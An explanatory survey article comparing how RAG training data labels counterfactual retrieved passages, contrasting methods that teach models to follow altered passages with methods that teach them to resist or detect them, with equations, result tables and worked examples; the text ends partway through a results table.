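# Should Language Models Follow or Reject False Retrieved Passages? How Training Data Labels Counterfactual Evidence

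## Counterfactual passages and the two labels they can carry

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component fetches documents and a language model answers a question with those documents as part of its input, as when a chat assistant searches the web before replying. Some of the documents are false, out of date or about something else, so researchers train models on examples that contain bad documents. To make one kind of example, they take a passage that answers a question correctly and change it to give a false answer, but they disagree about which answer to mark as correct. Some mark the false answer, which teaches the model to follow the passage, and others mark the true one, which teaches it to reject the passage.

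### Documents and memory

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, introduced RAG under that name. They cut Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words and stored a vector for each chunk, a list of numbers that represents its content. A retriever turned each incoming question into a vector as well and picked the chunks that matched it best, five or ten of them during training. A generator, in their case a language model with 400 million parameters, then read the question together with each chunk and assigned probabilities to possible answers. With x for the question, z for a retrieved chunk and y for an answer, one of their two versions computed

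p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

where the sum runs over the retrieved chunks, so that a chunk counts for more the better it matches the question. Many later systems skip the sum and simply paste the retrieved text in front of the question. Either way the model can handle questions beyond its training data, at the price of extra storage and computation, as *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) notes.

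The generator can also draw on its weights, the numbers fixed by training. Parametric knowledge, or memory for short, is what a model can answer from its weights alone, with no document supplied. On Natural Questions, a standard set of questions with reference answers, Lewis and colleagues' system correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved document contained the correct answer. Researchers usually measure memory by asking the question "closed-book", without any document. This measure is rough. According to *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), a wrong closed-book answer doesn't prove that the fact is missing from the weights, because the right answer may be among the model's low-probability outputs, which never appear in ordinary use.

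### What a label does in training

A training label, or target, is the answer that the training procedure treats as correct for a given input. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights to make the target more probable, which lowers −log p(target | input). In preference training, each input comes with a preferred and a rejected answer, and training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, and training makes those that earn a high reward more probable. An answer might earn a high reward, for instance, by matching a reference answer.

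Researchers use all of these procedures on bad documents. *Parameters vs. Context* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) combines supervised fine-tuning on right answers with a penalty on wrong ones. It also cites Context-DPO, an earlier method that uses preference pairs to bring answers closer to the supplied text. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) uses reinforcement learning, in which the model answers each question with and without the retrieved text and learns from the rewards when to fall back on memory. In every procedure, the person preparing the data decides which answer is right by writing the target, ordering the preference pair or choosing the reference answer behind the reward.

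### Making a passage false

A counterfactual passage is a passage altered to state a false answer to a question. The standard way to make one is entity substitution. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) automated this method. Software finds questions whose answer is a person, date, number, organisation or location, then replaces every mention of that answer in the passage with another entity. In one example, the question is whom the United States fought in the First World War. The original passage has the country declaring war on Germany in April 1917, and the altered passage replaces Germany with Taiwan.

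Longpre and colleagues tried several rules for choosing the replacement answer. Corpus substitution, the rule they later used for training, picks a random answer of the same type from the same dataset, so a person replaces a person. Another rule picks the replacement by its popularity on Wikipedia. A third deliberately picks an answer of the wrong type, so in one passage the United Nations replaces Saint Peter as guardian of the gates of heaven. They also tried aliases, such as "Simon Peter" for "Saint Peter", which change the wording but not the fact. Human graders judged 84% of the corpus substitutions grammatical, compared with 98% of unaltered passages. When asked to pick out the answer, they chose the expected words 82% of the time, compared with 91% for unaltered passages.

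The procedure turns a question, answer and passage (q, a, c) into (q, a′, c′), where c′ is the altered passage and a′ is the substituted answer. Longpre and colleagues define a′ as the new correct answer, so the original version of the procedure specified the label as well as how to alter the passage.

*Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory* (Li, Rawat and colleagues, 2022) describes a training method called knowledge-aware fine-tuning, which uses counterfactual passages. In one example, the question is which rock group Dave Gilmour and Roger Waters were in. The passage, from a biography of Waters, describes his reunion with his old bandmates for the Live 8 event, but the band's name has been changed to The Rolling Stones. Given this passage, a T5 model with 13 billion parameters answered "Pink Floyd" without this training. After the training, it answered "The Rolling Stones"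 and added that the answer came from the context.

For this example, the *follow label* is "The Rolling Stones" and the *resist label* is "Pink Floyd". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model reading the altered passage gives "Pink Floyd" a probability of 0.90 and "The Rolling Stones" 0.05. Under the resist label, its loss is −ln 0.90, about 0.1, and training changes the model very little. Under the follow label, its loss is −ln 0.05, about 3.0, and training changes the model much more, to make "The Rolling Stones" more likely. The probabilities of all answers sum to one, so the model cannot give both answers a high probability for the same input.

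Substitution does not require the first choice. Hong, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Why So Gullible?*, borrowed the procedure from Longpre and colleagues, swapping names such as Michael Jordan for Kobe Bryant, but kept the true answer as the target. Their model reads several passages at once and only some are altered, so it can often use a correct passage as well as its memory. Huang and colleagues train their model to give the true answer even when the retrieved text as a whole is misleading and only the model's memory supports that answer.

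Both practices are still in use, as is entity substitution. *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* (2024) calls substitution the most popular way of testing systems on conflicting knowledge. *Benchmarking Multimodal Knowledge Conflict for Large Multimodal Models* (2025) observes that most datasets of such conflicts are synthetic, built either by substitution or by having a language model write the contradiction. Kehelella and Dutta (2026), in *COFFEQA*, still use the same five types of answer, but a language model now makes the edit and corrects the grammar around it. Their small model learns to give the false answer. *Search From the Start* (2026) applies the follow view to evaluation. One of its tests supplies retrieved text giving Albert Einstein's birth year as 1889 (it was 1879) and measures how far the model's preference shifts towards 1889. A large shift is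 scored as a good result, as a sign that the model uses what it retrieves.

### Irrelevant passages and real changes

Two other kinds of passage are easily confused with counterfactual ones, but people who disagree about how to label counterfactual passages agree on how to label these two.

An irrelevant passage doesn't answer the question. Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023), in *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, give the example of a user who asks who plays Jason on the television series *General Hospital*. Llama-2-13B answered correctly without a document, but incorrectly when the search returned a text about an actor named Jason who played someone called Cooper. Yoran and colleagues say that relevant text should improve a robust model's answers and irrelevant text should not make them worse. To train models to withstand irrelevant text, they pair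 questions with low-ranked or random passages and keep the reference answer as the target.

Li and colleagues, who use follow labels, also train the model to ignore irrelevant passages. For these passages, the target is the model's closed-book answer from before training, even if that answer was wrong. Yoran and colleagues use a different target, but it also teaches the model to ignore the passage.

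Li and colleagues count a passage as relevant only if it logically entails an answer to the question, so being on topic isn't enough. By this test the altered text about Waters is relevant, because it entails an answer, even though that answer is false. For this reason, Hong and colleagues object to sorting retrieved documents only into relevant and irrelevant. More recently, Huang and colleagues group misleading and irrelevant text together as cases where the model should rely on memory. That is consistent if the target is always the true answer, but it hides a difference, because an irrelevant passage offers no competing answer and a model loses nothing by ignoring it.

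The other sort of passage reports a real change in the world. Lewis and colleagues listed 82 political offices whose holder had changed between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked their system who held each one, first with a copy of Wikipedia from the earlier date and then with one from the later date. With the copy that matched the year, the system named the right office holder 70% of the time for 2016 and 68% for 2018. With the wrong copy, the figures fell to 12% and 4%. Replacing the documents updated the answers without retraining, which is a large part of why people use RAG, and researchers who train with resist labels want to keep this ability. Huang and colleagues, for example, include training cases where the model's memory is wrong and the retrieved text is right, and train the model to use the text.

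*ConflictBank* (2024) distinguishes conflicts caused by misinformation from those caused by changes over time, and *DYNAMICQA* (2024) reports the same two causes from an earlier survey. The distinction is sound, but it concerns where a passage came from, and a model usually receives only the text.

Li and colleagues wrote a prompt to get a language model to invent false answers. For the question of who runs Amazon, it lists Jeff Bezos as the real answer and a businessman named Richard D. Fairbank as a fake one. Andy Jassy has replaced Bezos. If a model's training data stop before the handover, a passage naming Jassy and a passage naming Fairbank both entail an answer, name a person, and contradict the model's memory. A researcher swapping names at random while Bezos still ran Amazon could have produced the sentence naming Jassy, and it would then have been a counterfactual passage. The same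 sentence is now true, and a model trained to resist it would be wrong.

Some altered passages contain clues that they are false. Entity substitution changes one name but not the surrounding text, so the altered passage about Waters still lists Mason, Wright and Gilmour as his bandmates, and a model that knows rock music well has reason to be suspicious. Longpre and colleagues grant that when the replacement is nonsensical, a model "may have good reason to doubt" the passage. Other passages contain no such clues. Li and colleagues also have a sentence about the meeting that dissolved the Warsaw Pact in 1991, in which the only oddity is that Russia replaces Hungary.

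Evidence on whether models can tell the difference is limited. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) compared random false replacements with replacements that were valid alternative answers to the same question. The model treated the two similarly on one set of questions but accepted the valid alternatives more readily on another. The second result would suggest some sensitivity to plausibility, but every score in the part of that set with answers unseen in training is a multiple of one third, so the set may be tiny.

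### Faithful answers and true answers

An answer is context-faithful if it agrees with the supplied passage, whether or not the passage is true. An answer is true if it agrees with the world. People often use one word for both kinds of failure. *Conflicts in Texts* (2025), for instance, defines hallucination as any output that departs from real-world facts or from the given input. By that definition, a model that reads the altered text about Waters hallucinates whichever band it names, because "The Rolling Stones" departs from the facts and "Pink Floyd" departs from the input.

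Crossing the state of the model's memory with the state of the passage shows where faithfulness and truth come apart.

| | Passage right | Passage wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Memory right** | Both support the true answer, and giving it is also faithful. | A faithful answer is false and a true answer is unfaithful. The altered Pink Floyd passage belongs here. |
| **Memory wrong** | A faithful answer is true. A passage that reports a real change belongs here. | A faithful answer is false, and memory has no true answer to offer instead. |

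Huang and colleagues sort their training data in almost exactly this way. They mark whether memory, the retrieved text or both support the true answer, and they discard cases where neither does, which they see as more about recognising unanswerable questions. Yoran and colleagues similarly drop simple questions that a strong language model cannot answer unaided, to avoid teaching their own model to make things up. Examples in the bottom right cell can still carry a follow label, because the passage always supplies a target, though a false one.

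Li and colleagues test obedience to the passage using only cases from the top right cell. They choose questions that all five of their untuned models answer correctly closed-book, and then falsify the passage. On this test, a model that copied every passage would get full marks for faithfulness, and one that ignored every passage would get full marks for truth. The scores can show which habit a model has acquired, but not which is better. That depends on how often real disagreements belong in the top right cell and how often in the bottom left, where memory is out of date and the passage is correct. The model sees a disagreement in both cases and isn't told whether its memory or the passage is correct.

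Occasionally the request settles whether a model should follow a false document. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) describes earlier work in which, given the same conflict, a model should follow the document if the task is to answer from it and resist it if the task is to answer from the model's own knowledge. But someone who asks which group Gilmour and Waters were in usually hasn't specified either task. They may want the name of the band, or they may want to know what the document contains, and they may or may not have reason to rely on its source. The training example still needs one answer, so whoever labels it must choose between "The Rolling Stones" and "Pink Floyd" and decide whether the answer should be the same for every user and every source.

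## Labels that make the model follow the passage

The argument for marking "The Rolling Stones" as the correct answer starts with the cost of keeping a model up to date. Facts change, but a model's weights stay the same until someone retrains it. Li and colleagues give the example of the English Premier League winner, which may change every year. Retraining a large model for each change costs too much, and they argue that it would be hard to do cleanly even with unlimited resources. Training on one fact can disturb others, and a single fact appears in so many sentences, sometimes only by implication, that even preparing corrected training texts is difficult.

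Their alternative leaves the weights unchanged. The operator keeps a list of corrections in plain language, and the system puts the relevant ones before the question. This works only if the model follows the supplied text over its memory, and many models don't. Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Context-DPO*, tested models on altered passages about well-known facts. Llama-2-7B gave the passage's answer 61.5% of the time, GPT-4 32.6% and GPT-4o 12.1%. Li and colleagues also found that larger models ignored the passage more often. If that trend holds (Bi and colleagues say it needs more testing), better models will be harder to correct this way unless someone trains them to follow corrections.

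### What agreement cannot show

If a passage gives Paris as the capital of France and the model answers "Paris", we can't tell from the answer whether the model used the passage or ignored it. In *Faithfulness-QA*, Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026) argue that only a passage that contradicts the model's memory can separate following the passage from agreeing with it by accident, and they build their dataset on this point. Training on the Paris example also does very little to teach the model to use the passage, because the loss is small when memory alone already makes "Paris" very likely.

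If the model's memory holds no answer, because the question concerns a private document or an invented town, then a correct answer must have come from the passage. Such questions can show that the model is able to use a passage, even without a conflict between the passage and its memory. But teaching or testing which source the model follows when the two disagree requires examples with a conflict.

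But a true passage that corrects an outdated memory also creates a conflict, and everyone agrees on how to label it. So the argument supports training on conflicts, but does not by itself support labeling false passages as correct. The reason for doing that is mostly practical. Real changes are scarce (Lewis and colleagues worked with 82 political offices), and which of them conflict with a model's memory depends on its training cutoff. Substitution can turn almost any factual question into a conflict. Ju and colleagues produced nearly 100,000 altered passages in about five and a half hours on one ordinary computer.

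### Ranking the passage above memory

Li and colleagues' method, knowledge-aware fine-tuning (KAFT), turns the argument into a fixed order of priority:

relevant passage > memory > irrelevant passage

Let M be the model before this training and M′ the model after it. Let q be the question, c the passage and a the answer that the passage supports, and let r be 1 if the passage entails an answer and 0 if it doesn't. The training targets are then

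r = 1: M′(c + q) = a

r = 0: M′(c + q) = M(q)

where the plus sign joins two pieces of text. Neither equation contains a term for whether the passage is true. Li and colleagues do mention, as future work, that one could rank several sources by trustworthiness. Nor does the model receive r as an input. It has to work out from the text whether the passage is relevant, and the targets make it write down its verdict next to the answer.

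| Passage supplied | Answer in the target | Tag in the target |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant and unaltered | Reference answer | from context |
| Counterfactual | Substituted false answer | from context |
| Irrelevant | The model's own closed-book answer | irrelevant context |
| None | The model's own closed-book answer | empty context |

The top two rows have the same tag, so the model learns to present true and false answers in the same way. Based on the mixing weights in the paper's appendix, only about one in twenty training examples was counterfactual.

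Li and colleagues applied the method to two sizes of T5 and three of PaLM, the largest with 540 billion parameters. They measured *controllability* as the share of altered passages for which the model's output contains over 80% of the words in the false answer. They measured *robustness* as the share of irrelevant but on-topic passages from which the model avoids copying an answer. They mainly compared the method with noisy fine-tuning, their term for the usual practice of training on the reference answer whether or not the passage supports it.

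With KAFT, the largest PaLM model was 24 times as controllable as it was after noisy fine-tuning, and about as good on ordinary passages. The ratio is so large partly because the noisily fine-tuned model scored so low on controllability. It must have scored about 4% or less, since no score can exceed 100%. Robustness was six times as high as after noisy fine-tuning and 1.6 times as high as before any fine-tuning. Adding the counterfactual passages lowered robustness slightly. Even so, the results are evidence against one worry about follow labels, that training a model to follow false passages will also make it copy from irrelevant ones.

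Training could also make the model memorize the false answers. Li and colleagues checked by asking the training questions again without any passage. The 540-billion-parameter model gave the false answer 0.6% of the time before training and 0.7% after. The worst case was the smaller T5 model, which went from 6.1% to 7.2%. So the model learns to answer from the passage but memorizes very few of the false answers.

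Li and colleagues attribute most of the gain in controllability to false passages, but their own comparisons show a considerable gain without them.

| Training data | PaLM 62B | T5 XXL |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy fine-tuning | 15% | 37% |
| KAFT without counterfactual passages | 33% | 54% |
| The same, also without TriviaQA | 52% | 69% |

The figures are controllability scores. TriviaQA pairs trivia questions with passages from a search system, many of which mention the answer without supporting it. Training on such examples teaches the model that passages are of little use. Removing them more than tripled PaLM 62B's score for following false passages, although it had seen no false passages in training. Li and colleagues' definition of this harmful noise also covers examples that require the model to ignore a passage that does imply an answer, which includes every resist label.

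### Rewarding the faithful answer over the stubborn one

KAFT shows the model one target per input, whereas Bi and colleagues show it two answers and train it to prefer the one from the passage. They built their dataset, ConFiQA, from facts that models were likely to have learned. They collected popular subjects from the most visited Wikipedia pages of 2016 to 2023 and took 30,295 facts about them from Wikidata, a public database that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object. GPT-4 then wrote a description of about 100 words around each true fact, and software replaced the object with another of the same type. They replaced the object afterwards because a language model asked to describe a false fact directly might ignore or contradict it.

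ConFiQA has three parts with 6,000 examples each. One part has questions about single facts. The other two have questions that require a chain of two to four facts, with one fact altered in one part and all of them altered in the other. For example, a question in the last part is about the head of state of the country where the footballer Bobby Moore holds citizenship. The true chain runs from Moore to the United Kingdom to Charles III. In the altered text, Moore is American and the president of the United States is Željko Komšić, a Bosnian politician. The *faithful* answer follows the altered chain to Komšić, while the *stubborn* answer follows the true chain to Charles III. Every example contains both answers, and later researchers have reused the data with the stubborn answer marked as correct instead of the faithful one.

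The software makes mistakes. In a passage about the Indian film *Gully Boy*, it changed "Set in the streets of Mumbai" to "Set United States of America the streets of Mumbai", presumably because it mistook "in" for India's country code.

Training uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard form of preference training. The loss is

L = −E [ log σ( β log (π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log (π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)) ) ]

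Here x is the altered passage with the question, y_w is the faithful answer and y_l is the stubborn one. π_θ(y | x) is the probability of an answer under the model being trained, and π_ref(y | x) is its probability under a frozen copy of the original model. The number β sets how strongly the loss reacts to departures from the original model, σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and E is the average over all pairs. At the start the two models are identical, so both log ratios are 0 and the loss is −ln 0.5, about 0.69. If β is 1 and training doubles the probability of the faithful answer and halves that of the stubborn one, the loss falls to −ln 0.8, about 0.22. The model learns to follow the passage only because the faithful answer is labelled y_w, and swapping y_w and y_l would train it to resist.

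The next table shows how often each model gave the passage's false answer to single-fact questions. It includes plain supervised fine-tuning on the faithful answers, which Bi and colleagues ran for comparison.

| Model | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Context-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 61.5% | 63.2% | 92.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 35.8% | 36.9% | 69.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 39.3% | 39.4% | 78.6% |
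| Qwen2-7B | 24.0% | 24.8% | 74.3% |

Preference training had a large effect and supervised fine-tuning almost none. On the chained questions, too, fine-tuning never raised a score by more than 2.1 points. Bi and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning fails to generalise the aim of being faithful, whereas preference training captures it by comparing pairs. This is hard to reconcile with KAFT, which produced very large gains through supervised fine-tuning on follow labels. On three of the four models, fine-tuning also did worse than rewording the prompt to present the passage as something Bob said and ask for the answer "in Bob's opinion". The fine-tuning may therefore have been too weak, so the comparison provides little evidence about supervised fine-tuning in general.

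Scores for untrained models are also hard to compare across papers because the scoring rules differ. Bi and colleagues give no credit to an answer that mentions the true fact or denies the false one. *REFO* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same kind of Llama-3 model on the same part of ConFiQA but accepted any answer that contained the expected words. The untrained model scored 81.9% in *REFO*, compared with 35.8% in Bi and colleagues' tests. The prompts may also have differed, but the scoring rule probably explains part of the gap, since an answer that reports the passage's claim and then corrects it passes under *REFO*'s rule and fails under Bi and colleagues'.

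Bi and colleagues also conclude that their training does no harm. They checked this with TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of whether models repeat common human falsehoods, and none of its three scores changed by much more than two points for any model. On this basis, they recommend making training for context-faithfulness a standard part of preparing language models.

The test supplies no passages. It shows that the model retained its knowledge after training, as Li and colleagues' closed-book check also did, but it cannot show whether the model became more likely to accept false passages. The evidence on that is in the main results, where the rate at which Qwen2-7B gave a false answer because a passage stated it rose from 24.0% to 74.3%. Bi and colleagues count this as an improvement, which it is if the model should follow the passage. They also acknowledge that they haven't tested the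 method extensively in typical retrieval settings.

Wang and colleagues show that preference training can work without falsified passages. They take ordinary search questions and documents and have the model answer each question once with the document and once without. Training treats the answer given with the document as the preferred one. A separate model scores how well the document supports each answer, and training uses only the pairs whose scores differ enough. The conflicts therefore come from existing disagreements between the model's answers and the documents. In later rounds, training treats the newer model's answer as preferred over the previous version's.

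A variant of the method adds attention to the loss. A language model assigns weights to the earlier text for each word it generates. Wang and colleagues compute how much of that weight goes to the document and how much to the answer so far, then multiply the term inside σ in the DPO loss by a factor that grows with the document's share. On passages altered by Longpre and colleagues' method, Llama-3-8B gave the false answer 73.5% of the time before training, 90.1% after training without the attention factor and 88.2% with it. The factor raised the rate of false answers for the other two models tested, and Wang and colleagues report that it speeds up the early rounds. So a model can learn to follow false passages from training documents that nobody falsified, much as KAFT's comparisons suggested.

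### Making conflicts in bulk

Most researchers who train models to follow the passage still falsify passages, and recent work has focused on producing them with little effort or using few of them. Ju and colleagues' dataset is the largest discussed here. Their program applies entity substitution to questions from TriviaQA and from SQuAD, a collection of questions on Wikipedia paragraphs. It draws each replacement from a bank of 76,953 entries, with up to five attempts to find one of roughly similar length, and records it as the "faithful answer", the training target.

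Each example must then pass six filters. The new name must appear in the altered passage but not in the original. The passage must have changed and be at least 50 characters long. The old name must have occurred no more than ten times, and the new name must have at least two characters. Of 174,640 questions, 99,094 remained. The most common reason for failure was that the answer wasn't a name, date or number.

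None of the filters checks whether the result makes sense. In one altered passage, the actor David Soul was born in "Amritsar, Illinois", and the same replacement produced a baseball team called the Amritsar White Sox. In another, the Virgin Mary appears at Lourdes in 1858 to someone called Kiyomori. In a third example, the question is which island group uses the rufiyaa and the target answer is "Sri Lanka", but the Maldives still appears in the snippet printed beside it. This may be a mistake in the paper, or the substitution may have failed, since the filters don't check that the old name is gone. Ju and colleagues did check this in an audit of 200 examples, all of which passed, but the audit was automatic and covered only SQuAD, and the rufiyaa question comes from TriviaQA.

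A deeper problem is that the argument for the dataset, that only a conflict with the model's memory is informative, requires knowing what the model remembers. Li and colleagues checked this before testing controllability, but Ju and colleagues did not question any model. Their dataset therefore contains an unknown number of cases where the model never knew the original answer and has no memory to override.

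They also trained no model on the data, which they list as a limitation, so the dataset provides no evidence yet that its labels work. According to the acknowledgments, an AI agent carried out the whole project, from the idea to the draft, with humans supervising and correcting it.

Kehelella and Dutta go the other way and use very few examples, between 16 and 256, to train a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". Half of the examples are true passages and half are altered versions of them with the false answer as the target. Unlike Ju and colleagues, they test whether each false answer really depends on its passage. They compute

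CLR = L(a′ | q, c′) / L(a′ | q)

where L is the teacher's loss on the false answer a′, with the altered passage c′ in the numerator and from the question q alone in the denominator. If the loss is 6.0 without the passage and 0.3 with it (invented figures), the ratio is 0.05, and the passage is clearly what makes the answer likely. They divide this ratio by a measure of how closely the teacher's own answer matches a′, and keep the example only if the result is low.

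Replacing half of the true examples with altered ones improved the student models' answers on ordinary passages. Averaged over five sets of questions, the T5 student's score for word overlap with the reference answer rose from 66.4 to 69.3, and the Qwen2.5 student's from 66.2 to 67.7. On test passages with swapped answers, T5's score rose from 66.7 to 69.6 and Qwen2.5's from 49.2 to 53.6. The gains are small, but those on ordinary passages suggest that training on false passages can make a small model better at finding answers in a passage, which is useful even to someone who never wants it to repeat a falsehood.

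### False is not the same as new

The original argument for follow labels was that facts change, but most of the altered passages in the training data are false rather than updated, such as one that puts Roger Waters in The Rolling Stones. A model trained on them could learn that the passage may be more recent than its memory, or it could learn to answer with whatever name of the right type the passage contains. The targets don't favour either lesson.

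Some of the examples encourage the model to overlook signs that a passage is false. To give the target answer "Amritsar", a model must learn to overlook the word "Illinois" next to it. Wang and colleagues illustrate the success of their training with a document that says a single season of the television series *Chicago Fire* has 775 episodes. The model's attention to this document increases after training, though a reader who noticed the number would trust the document less.

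Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulRAG*, object to forced adherence on different grounds. They say that methods for making a model follow the passage work by suppressing its memory, and that this damages its understanding of the passage. They sort errors on conflicting passages into over-confidence errors, where the model relies on its memory, and incorrect-match errors, where it uses the passage instead but takes the wrong information from it.

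| Test and method | Over-confidence errors | Incorrect-match errors |
|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue, unmodified model | 13.6% | 5.2% |
| MuSiQue, special prompt | 9.0% | 6.4% |
| MuSiQue, modified decoding | 7.3% | 14.3% |
| SQuAD, unmodified model | 16.4% | 7.1% |
| SQuAD, special prompt | 9.0% | 14.1% |
| SQuAD, modified decoding | 9.0% | 16.4% |

Each MuSiQue question requires several facts to answer. Modified decoding adjusts word probabilities as the model writes. On both tests, it removed over-confidence errors but added even more incorrect matches, so total errors rose. Special prompts lowered the total, though on SQuAD only from 23.5% to 23.1%.

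These figures don't apply directly to follow labels, because none of the methods in the table involves training. Training also seems not to have caused the same damage. KAFT left performance on ordinary passages roughly unchanged. When Wang and colleagues tested Context-DPO on Llama-3-8B, the model's scores on ordinary Natural Questions and SQuAD passages rose by two or three points.

On these tests, the answer in the altered passage is evidently the one marked correct, so the scores measure how well a model follows the passage rather than how gullible it is. Models scored below 20% without the passage and around 70% with it. Zhang and colleagues criticize models that adopt retrieved claims "without critically evaluating their correctness". Their own method has the model write out what it knows, compare this with the passage and reason about the differences before answering. With Llama-3.1-8B,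 it raised the score on the altered SQuAD passages from 69.5% to 86.3%. This means the method makes the model better at following the passage, so the objection that the passage is false applies to it as well.

Defenders of follow labels have two replies to that objection. The first is that many systems answer only from documents the operator has chosen. If a law firm's assistant answers questions about a contract, it should give the notice period in that contract, even if a different period is usual elsewhere. Bi and colleagues mention such closed-domain applications as a reason for strict adherence, and Wang and colleagues point to fields where someone must be able to trace an answer to its source. In these settings the operator is responsible for fixing a false document, and a model that silently corrected it would make the fault harder to find. This is a good reply for such systems, but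 it doesn't support Bi and colleagues' recommendation to train language models this way as standard practice, since the same models also answer from documents that nobody has checked.

The other reply is right that a model often can't tell a false sentence from a new one and must accept both or lose the updates, but this isn't true for every fact. ConFiQA alters 41 kinds of relation. Some of them, such as a country's head of government, a company's chief executive or a team's head coach, change often. Others, such as the author of a book or a person's native language, don't change, and a passage that contradicts a reliable memory of them is much more likely to be wrong than new. If updates were the only purpose, follow labels could be limited to the first group, but Bi and colleagues use them on both. Even within the first group, the label doesn't distinguish a real successor, such as Jassy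 at Amazon, from an invented one, such as Fairbank.

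## Labels that make the model resist the passage

A model that accepts both Jassy and Fairbank as answers is only as accurate as its documents, and researchers use resist labels because documents are often wrong. Hong and colleagues attribute the errors to outdated and fabricated pages. They were most worried about text generated by language models, which can fill the web with fluent errors that a search component then retrieves for another model.

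A wrong passage can leave a model worse off than no passage at all. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* tested Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on the single-fact questions in ConFiQA, Bi and colleagues' dataset of altered passages. The model's exact match (EM) score, the share of its answers identical to the reference answer after minor tidying, was 32.3% without a passage and 11.3% with a wrong one. *RAGStress* (2026) cites earlier evidence of the same effect, and *Worse than Zero-shot?* (2025) offers a fact-checking dataset for testing it. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) argues that making a model rely more on its context can be a mistake if the retrieved evidence is false.

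With correct passages, the same model's score rose from 31.7% to 74.4%, a gain about twice as large as the loss from wrong ones. On these figures, retrieval still raises the score overall as long as fewer than about two-thirds of the passages are wrong. Researchers who use resist labels want to keep the gain and avoid the loss, so they make the true answer the training target whatever the passage claims.

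This keeps labelling simple, because the reference answer is the correct label for every example. The model's task is hard, because it needs some basis for departing from the passage. That basis could be the other retrieved documents, knowledge stored in its weights, or something odd about the passage itself.

### Training a model to spot altered documents

Discern and Answer (Hong et al., 2023) builds on a small model with 220 million parameters. An encoder processes each document separately, converting it and the question into vectors. A decoder then reads all the vectors at once and writes the answer. Hong and colleagues added a discriminator, a single-layer network that estimates from one document's vectors the probability that someone altered the document. They trained all the parts together so that the vectors reaching the decoder would also carry information about which documents to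 distrust.

The training loss is the sum of three terms:

L = L_qa + L_bce + L_contra

L_qa = −log p(y | H)

L_bce = −(1/M) Σ [ t_m log p_m + (1 − t_m) log(1 − p_m) ]

L_contra = −log ( Σ_altered exp(p_m) / Σ_all exp(p_m) )

In the first term, y is the true answer and H stands for the vectors of all M documents. This term contains the resist label, since y stays the same however many documents contradict it. In the other two terms, p_m is the discriminator's probability that document m is altered, and t_m is 1 if it is and 0 if not. L_bce is the usual loss for yes-or-no classification. L_contra falls when altered documents get higher probabilities than unaltered ones, and is meant to stop the unaltered majority from dominating the training. On a sample of 256 questions, L_bce or L_contra alone achieved most of the improvement. Averaged over three levels of alteration, the score was 38.2%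 without the discriminator, 43.0% with L_bce alone, 42.6% with L_contra alone and 44.3% with both.

Hong and colleagues ran the main test on 1,830 questions from Natural Questions. Each question came with five documents, and they varied the share of documents altered by name swaps.

| Share of documents altered | EM without discriminator | EM with discriminator |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3% | 63.2% |
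| 15% | 47.7% | 51.8% |
| 25% | 40.0% | 45.6% |
| 35% | 30.6% | 36.4% |

The discriminator barely lowers scores when every document is sound. When some are altered, it recovers only about a fifth to a quarter of the points lost. Hong and colleagues trained a separate model for each level of alteration, so the share of altered documents was about the same in training as in the test. They defend this by saying that one could sample the web and measure how much of it is misleading. Few operators will have done so, and a poor guess would probably make results worse.

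The unaltered documents that stay in the set may not contain the true answer. Only about half of the test documents contained the answer, and only those could be altered. At the 35% level, Hong and colleagues altered three-quarters of them. Each question started with about 2.5 documents that contained the answer, and if the alterations fell independently, a question with two would lose both more than half the time. The model scored only 14.7% without documents, so for many of these questions, neither the documents nor the model's memory contained the answer that counted as correct.

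### Falsehood or traces of editing

When a quarter of the documents were altered, the discriminator flagged 65% of the altered ones, and 96% of the documents it flagged had been altered. It must have found some difference between true and altered documents, but it may be detecting something other than falsehood.

It judges each document separately, so it can't have compared them with each other. It also had little memory to check them against. Memory probably still contributed something, because a model may recognise a false statement more easily than it can produce the true one. But swapping names and dates can also make a document inconsistent. A document about Victoria's Secret, the lingerie company Roy Raymond founded, credited Patrick Denham "and his wife Gaye Raymond". Another, about an American football team's 1995 season, referred to the "between 1652 and 1674 Buffalo Bills season".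 Hong and colleagues checked a sample by hand and found that 27.5% of the altered documents clashed with their own context in ways like these.

A comparison with GPT-3.5, a much larger model, suggests that the small model relied on traces left by the edits rather than on its own knowledge. Hong and colleagues instructed GPT-3.5 to name the altered documents before answering. GPT-3.5 knew far more than the small model, scoring 36.8% without documents, but it flagged altered documents only slightly more accurately than chance. When 15%, 25% and 38% of the documents were altered, 21%, 32% and 43% of those it flagged were altered. The small model did better because it had trained on thousands of swapped names.

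Hong and colleagues argue that their discriminator doesn't use shortcuts, because it still worked on TriviaQA after training on Natural Questions alone. But they altered the TriviaQA documents with the same procedure, so any traces it left would appear in both datasets.

Hong and colleagues saw this danger and built a second dataset, MacNoise, to reduce it. In MacNoise, a language model rewrites a document to support a different answer and changes the surrounding details to match. In one rewritten document, the founder of Victoria's Secret is John Thompson and his wife is Gaye Thompson. Hong and colleagues found no contextual conflicts in their sample of these documents. They retrained the discriminator on rewrites by GPT-3.5 and tested it on rewrites by the stronger GPT-4.

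| Share of documents altered | Gain, name swaps | Gain, MacNoise | Gain, MacNoise on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 7.1 points | 1.2 points | 6.3 points |
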